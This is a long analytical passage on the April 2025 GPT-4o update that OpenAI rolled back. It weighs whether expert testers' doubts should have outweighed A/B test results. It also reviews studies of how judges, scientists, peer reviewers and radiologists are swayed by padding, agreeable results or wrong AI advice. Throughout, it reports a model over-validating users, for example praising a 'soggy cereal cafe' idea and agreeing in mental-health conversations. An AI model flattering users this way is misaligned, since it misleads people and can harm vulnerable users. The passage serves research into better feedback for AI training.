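OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

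### How much credit the testers deserve

The favourable reading is that experts noticed a fault that users' approval had hidden. OpenAI largely accepts this, saying that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important". Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about OpenAI's account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

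The less favourable reading is that the testers knew a document that explicitly discourages sycophancy, talked to a very sycophantic model at length, and still didn't clearly identify the fault. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the model's personality, so a complaint about tone could easily have seemed a matter of taste. But excessive praise is partly a matter of tone, so the testers who objected to the style may have been reacting to the sycophancy without calling it that.

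Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the testers more favorably in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, found that the update validated users too readily and in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

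The two accounts can both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, or if the decision-makers heard the objection only as a vague unease. Both sources also have a stake in their version, since a clear warning would make the team look better and OpenAI look worse. It seems safest to conclude that at least some testers disliked the over-validation, and that the formal review didn't record this as a reason to stop.

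Whether OpenAI should have trusted its testers' doubts depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, notes that weird models are common during development and that their faults are hard to pin down. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the sound ones, a model that makes them uneasy has an 18% chance of being seriously faulty. If they feel uneasy about only 10% of the sound ones, the chance is 47%. OpenAI hasn't published its testers' record on earlier updates, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

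According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted it among the recent updates that were too sycophantic. This makes the testers' record harder to judge, because neither the reporters nor OpenAI say whether the testers had objected to that version. If the testers hadn't, they may be better at noticing a sudden jump in flattery than a gradual increase.

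Ordinary people noticed the flattery too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. These users weren't a random sample, but their complaints show that people could spot the problem without being model designers. An average over A/B testers can hide such reactions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only 1% hated the update, that would still be 5 million people.

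The testers' task may therefore explain the difference as much as their expertise does. They were looking for faults, while the A/B users were trying to get something done and may have wanted the encouragement. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to ask some ordinary users to look for faults.

The testers also judged a whole model rather than labelling pairs of answers. Suppose an update raises the share of answers with excessive praise from 5% to 25%. A tester who reads 40 answers will see about ten examples instead of two, which is easy to notice. An annotator who compares one answer from each version will see no excessive praise in either about 71% of the time. When one answer does contain it, a single compliment may seem harmless. So even if the testers deserve full credit, the episode doesn't show that they would have chosen the less flattering answer in a labelling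 task.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because at least one measure of continued use also favoured the sycophantic version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that A/B testers were more likely to return to that version daily.

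In the longer account, OpenAI promised to change its launch process. It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes give expert testers more influence over which model OpenAI releases, but they don't replace users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with labels from specialists.

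### Clinicians and over-agreeable answers

OpenAI did bring in outside specialists for mental health, where agreeing with a user can be dangerous. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Among other things, they wrote ideal answers and rated the safety of the models' answers. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired reply acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this.

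Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. They found 39% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An answer could be undesired for reasons other than agreement, such as failing to mention a crisis line, so these figures don't isolate sycophancy. The review had no lay group for comparison, unlike some of the studies of specialists discussed earlier.

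The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If they called half the answers desirable, two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't report the share of answers rated desirable, which is needed to calculate kappa.

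Researchers have measured clinicians' agreement on several similar tasks. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether models gave in to simulated emergency patients. In *K-Bench* (2026), clinicians applied a detailed checklist to high-risk mental health conversations. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early trial of a safety test for chatbots, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a later trial of the same test. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated models' answers using a shared rubric.

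| Raters and task | Agreement | Corrected for chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians: did the model give in? | kappa 0.94 | Yes |
| Clinicians: chatbot safety, later VERA-MH trial | 0.77 | Yes |
| Clinicians: K-Bench checklist items | 89.4% | No |
| Clinicians: was the answer desirable? (OpenAI) | 71–77% | No |
| Clinicians: chatbot safety, early VERA-MH trial | 43% | No |
| Three psychiatrists: ratings on a shared rubric | ICC 0.09–0.30 | Yes |

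The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For the psychiatrists, that share was at most 30%. The measures used for the physicians and the psychiatrists aren't directly comparable, but the contrast between the two groups is too large for the difference in measures alone to explain. The physicians probably agreed more because they answered a narrow question about something visible in the text. Deciding whether a reply to a distressed person is good takes more judgement, and the psychiatrists may have weighed comfort and caution differently from one another.

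The physicians' high agreement is encouraging for using experts to identify sycophancy, but the task may not require a physician. In *SycoEval-EM*, a panel of three language models matched each physician's verdicts about as closely as the physicians matched each other's (kappa 0.96 and 0.94). Medical knowledge probably matters more for deciding which requests a model should refuse. Once someone has decided that, checking whether the model gave in may be fairly easy.

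For broader questions, automated judges can be much more lenient than clinicians. In the early VERA-MH trial, the automated judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. A developer relying on that judge would have thought the chatbots were much safer than the clinicians did.

Anthropic relies mainly on automated judges to test for sycophancy. In a post on users' wellbeing, it describes having one Claude model act out a conversation with the model under test and another grade the result, while people spot-check the grades. In-house experts advise on how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. The post does not include how often the grader agrees with specialists. However, Anthropic tells outside researchers who want to build wellbeing tests to compare their graders with human experts and report the agreement.

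OpenAI has since developed a benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with GPT-6.1 Terra in October, includes the benchmark among that model's evaluations. Specialists can influence a release through a test like this without judging every new model themselves.

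The conflict between experts' judgement and users' approval continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, while some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

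## How other professionals handle persuasive or agreeable material

Researchers in law, psychology and medicine have shown professionals the same material with and without something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as padding or a politically sympathetic defendant, or have deliberately given them wrong advice. Such experiments are still rare for preference labels. Most of them measured how much a cue changed people's judgements, although the participants weren't choosing between chatbot answers.

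### Details that a profession teaches people to ignore

Judges and lawyers resisted a cue that swayed the public in a 2016 experiment by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* The participants were 253 American state judges, just over 200 lawyers, at least 250 law students and 800 members of the public. Each ruled on two invented cases in which the wording of a law was ambiguous.

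In the first case, people had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants decided whether this counted as leaving "junk" or "debris". Half read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and half that it was for workers building a border fence. In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that the law forbade it. Depending on the version, the centre offered information on abortion or counselled women against it. Neither detail changes what the law means, but people with different political values tend to sympathise with different parties.

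The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over the two cases. A negative figure means they were less likely to find one.

| Group | Shift towards the congenial verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 | -2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 | -12 to 16 |
| Judges | -5 | -17 to 7 |

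Judges and lawyers both shifted clearly less than the public. The result is more certain for judges, because the lawyers' interval includes shifts more than half as large as the public's.

In the police case, sympathy may have moved the lawyers less than the public partly because the lawyers were more united. Between 82% and 95% of them found a violation, depending on their values and the version they read. The public split about evenly, and sympathy moved them by 16 points. A shift from 42% to 58% changes the log-odds by about 0.65, and the same change would move a group near 88% by only about 7 points. The littering case is a better test because the lawyers were less united on it (25 to 40% found a violation). Sympathy moved the public by 29 points, the lawyers by -1 and the judges by -6. The margins of error for the two professions are about 20 points, but both shifts are clearly below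 the public's.

Kahan and colleagues think that legal training works through pattern recognition. An experienced lawyer recognises a familiar kind of problem and notices the features that decide it. This protection didn't extend beyond the law. Judges and lawyers divided along the same political lines as everyone else when asked how serious the risks of climate change or marijuana legalisation were. Kahan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who were better at analytical reasoning were more polarised on such issues, so a developer who hires graduates may not be able to rely on their general intelligence to protect them outside their field.

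But the two halves of the study aren't quite parallel. The researchers varied the parties at random in the legal half but only asked for opinions in the other, where people with different values may have had different information as well as different sympathies. A closer comparison would have had the judges evaluate a non-legal text, such as a climate study with either a welcome or an unwelcome result.

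Weisberg and colleagues reported in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008) that neuroscience experts resisted another kind of irrelevant detail. Ordinary adults, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts rated good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena. Some of these explanations included neuroscience that Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, calls impressive-sounding but completely irrelevant. According to the abstract, which The New Atlantis quotes, all three groups preferred the good explanations, but the two non-expert groups found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience. The effect was particularly striking for bad explanations, because the neuroscience masked problems that people would otherwise have noticed.

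The experts' resistance is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers also relied on them to confirm that the neuroscience was irrelevant. If the experts had found it helpful, the researchers would naturally have concluded that the material was faulty, not that the experts had been fooled. Hosking and colleagues had the same problem when they used their own labels as the true error rate. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor say in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that later studies have replicated the original finding, but they mean the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, not the experts' immunity to it.

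The students are perhaps the more useful comparison for annotators. They were learning the subject and were still swayed, though the law students' estimated shift was about half the public's. Some familiarity with a field may not be enough to keep people from being swayed.

### Results that match a scientist's own views

Several experiments have found that scientists, though trained to judge a study by its methods, rate the same methods differently depending on the result. Koehler (1993) tested this with research on extrasensory perception (ESP), where opinions are strong. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) recounts that he sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics a questionnaire describing an invented but typical experiment. The experiment either found evidence for ESP or didn't, and it was either well or badly designed in details such as randomisation and whether the judges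 were blind to the condition.

About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups rated the study higher when its result matched their beliefs. The effect was slightly larger among the sceptics, but that difference could be chance, since only about ten sceptics rated each version.

The written comments count more strongly against the idea that training protects people against familiar kinds of flaws. Most were negative, and the well-designed study didn't get significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one. The sceptics criticised the better study less, but the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Koehler had no lay group, so we can't tell whether scientific training had reduced the bias without removing it.

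Other studies have found similar results. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* describes another experiment by Koehler, in which graduate students in science tended to favour research reports whose conclusions they agreed with. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, participants who were more sympathetic to the paranormal gave higher ratings to an abstract on parapsychology. This second result is a correlation between belief and rating, not an effect of changing the abstract's finding.

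Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, found the same bias outside ESP research, in ordinary peer review. He sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective, and they agreed poorly with one another.

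Marking down an unwelcome result isn't always irrational. Suppose half of all ESP studies have a hidden flaw, and that flawed studies find ESP 50% of the time and sound ones 5% of the time, by chance. A reader who is certain that ESP doesn't exist should then conclude that a study which found it has a 91% chance of being flawed:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

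For a study that found nothing, the chance is only 34%. A doctor reasons in the same way when she distrusts an argument for treating colds with antibiotics before she has found the mistake in it, and a developer would want her to reason that way.

This defence covers only flaws that a reader can't see. A paper reports how the study was randomised, so the result shouldn't change how a scientist rates the randomisation. Kahan and colleagues argue more generally that the weight of new evidence should depend on how researchers obtained it, not on whether it supports what the reader already believes. Mahoney's reviewers are harder to excuse than Koehler's sceptics, because a theoretical perspective in psychology is usually much less certain than the view that ESP doesn't exist.

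### Padding and praise in peer review

The cleanest test of the effect of length comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded ten real reviews of submitted papers from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the submitted paper's abstract and wrote out questions from the review form. They tried to make sure that none of this improved the review.

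The 458 raters had served at the same conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. The researchers chose people whose work was close to the paper's subject but who hadn't handled that paper. Each rater had the paper and saw one version of one review.

The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version at random, the padded review scores higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 65% for reviewers and 61% for meta-reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that seniority helped.

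Raters also scored four specific qualities from -2 to 2. Padding added no new content, but it raised a review's score for completeness by 0.83 and even its score for understanding the paper by 0.25. Like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, the researchers who rated these reviews seem to have let a general impression affect their answers to narrow questions.

Wu and Aji's graduates and the experts in MultiPref also favoured longer answers, but those answers could contain more useful material. The NeurIPS experiment deliberately added useless words, and specialists with the paper in front of them still favoured the longer versions. This experiment had no lay group either, so it shows that expertise doesn't remove the bias, but not whether expertise affects it.

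Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They found 418 pairs in which the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting the paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and similar ratings from non-authors. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average and preferred it 82% of the time, again counting ties as half. People with no stake in the paper showed no strong trend in either direction. This comparison separates expertise from having a stake better than anything in the research on preference labels, though it wasn't a randomised experiment.

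The authors presumably knew their subject at least as well as the others did. An author may sometimes see that a hostile review has misread the paper when nobody else can, so superior knowledge could explain part of the gap. But it seems unlikely to explain most of a 1.4-point difference, which is more than twice the effect of the padding.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical experiments have tested how professionals handle wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

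| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The middle column may matter more to a developer, because it shows that the three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Anyone who had tested them only on those mammograms would have seen no reason to pay for experience.

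Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which is a high error rate, and no real patients were at risk. The radiologists might be more careful in a clinic, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

A course in using AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial. According to NEJM Clinician, the participants were 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group was offered sound suggestions, and the other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted them. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that the diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with sound suggestions and 14 points lower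 with flawed ones. The share of top-choice diagnoses that were correct was also 18.3 points lower with flawed suggestions.

These figures probably overstate the harm that bad advice does. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. If the doctors would have scored 78% on their own, only about half of the 14-point gap would be harm from bad advice, and the rest would be benefit from good advice. On the other hand, nearly a third of the participants apparently never looked at the suggestions. If the suggestions had no effect on those participants, the gap among the rest was about 20 points.

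Radiologists were harder to mislead in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience and gave each 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

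When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw only its diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. A detailed argument for the wrong diagnosis therefore didn't make them noticeably more likely to accept it. Those who saw the ranked list of diagnoses gave the model's first choice 63 to 80% of the time when it was wrong, so seeing more options doesn't necessarily make people more critical.

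These percentages rest on few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. A radiologist also counted as following the advice whenever her diagnosis matched GPT-4's, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. The conclusion that the explanation didn't do much damage is safer than the exact figures for the list.

Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group (interval 5 to 19). Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases in this format and on 65% with the first choice in its list. On cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer did best. But a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured the step-by-step format, so visible reasoning may also have helped the radiologists check the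 answer.

### How far one pattern fits

These findings partly fit a rule that expertise protects people within their field against flaws their profession trains them to notice, but not against length, congenial conclusions or plausible advice. The rule describes the neuroscience experts well, but it fits the judges only in the cases where they were protected. It also fits the padded reviews, since reviewers learn to look for mistakes in a paper and not for filler in another review.

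However, the rule fails in both directions. Wrong suggestions swayed breast radiologists reading mammograms, and unwelcome results swayed scientists weighing methods, even though these tasks are central to their training. The judges resisted an agreeable conclusion, although they were supposed to be weak at this, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came with a plausible argument.

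Whether training gives people a firm answer of their own may matter more. Most lawyers and judges agreed on one reading of each law, whatever their politics, but Mahoney's reviewers disagreed about the same manuscripts. Two evaluators at NeurIPS who ranked the same pair of reviews put them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% that random scores would give. When people grade a mammogram or a peer review on a scale, an outside influence can move their judgement a little without their noticing anything wrong.

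This explanation is also a guess made after seeing the results. The studies differ in profession, task, cue and decade, and the police case shows that a group that already agrees will move less for purely mathematical reasons. Researchers could test the explanation by asking specialists to judge answers without any cue, then adding the cue and checking whether it has less effect, in log-odds, on the answers they had agreed about.

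### From professional judgement to paid annotation

Annotators are usually third-party raters, so they are closer to the outside evaluators at NeurIPS than to the authors. This is encouraging, because the authors strongly preferred favourable reviews, while people with no stake showed little sign of that preference. This contrast also supports Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts. Some specialists do this, and they would lose the protection of having no stake, however much they know.

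Annotators with no stake in the user's view can still have views of their own. Koehler's scientists and Mahoney's reviewers had nothing to gain from the studies they rated, but they still favoured the ones they agreed with. An economist who judges answers about the minimum wage may do the same. Her labels would then look like agreement bias when she shares the user's opinion and like resistance to that bias when she doesn't. The result across a dataset would depend on which opinions are common among the specialists a vendor recruits. This should matter little for plain factual errors and more for questions on which the field is divided.

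Wrong medical advice is a harsher test than most preference labeling. The mammogram readers saw a single suggestion from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. An annotator sees two answers, and if one corrects the other, she can use it to find the mistake. She also knows that her job is to find the better answer, not to finish a diagnosis with an assistant's help. But when both answers contain the same mistake, she, like the mammogram readers, has no correction to compare against.

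The effect of length probably carries over most directly to annotators. It doesn't depend on having an opinion about the subject or trusting AI, and it appeared among volunteers who could consult the source and had nothing to gain. Seeing a padded and an unpadded answer side by side might make the repetition easier to notice, but it also draws attention to the difference in length. The preference datasets give little reason to think that comparing answers removes the bias.

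None of these experiments varied how people were paid, so they can't show whether professionals become less resistant when they earn more by working faster. The judges resisted even though their rulings had no real consequences, which suggests that habit can be enough to stop a cue from influencing a decision when the problem is short and familiar. Habit is less likely to be enough when a long answer has to be checked line by line. The judges were also an unusually selected group. Many contractors with a degree and a year or two of work experience may be closer to the law students, whose estimated shift lay between the lawyers' and the public's, though the margin of error was too wide to tell which it was closer to.
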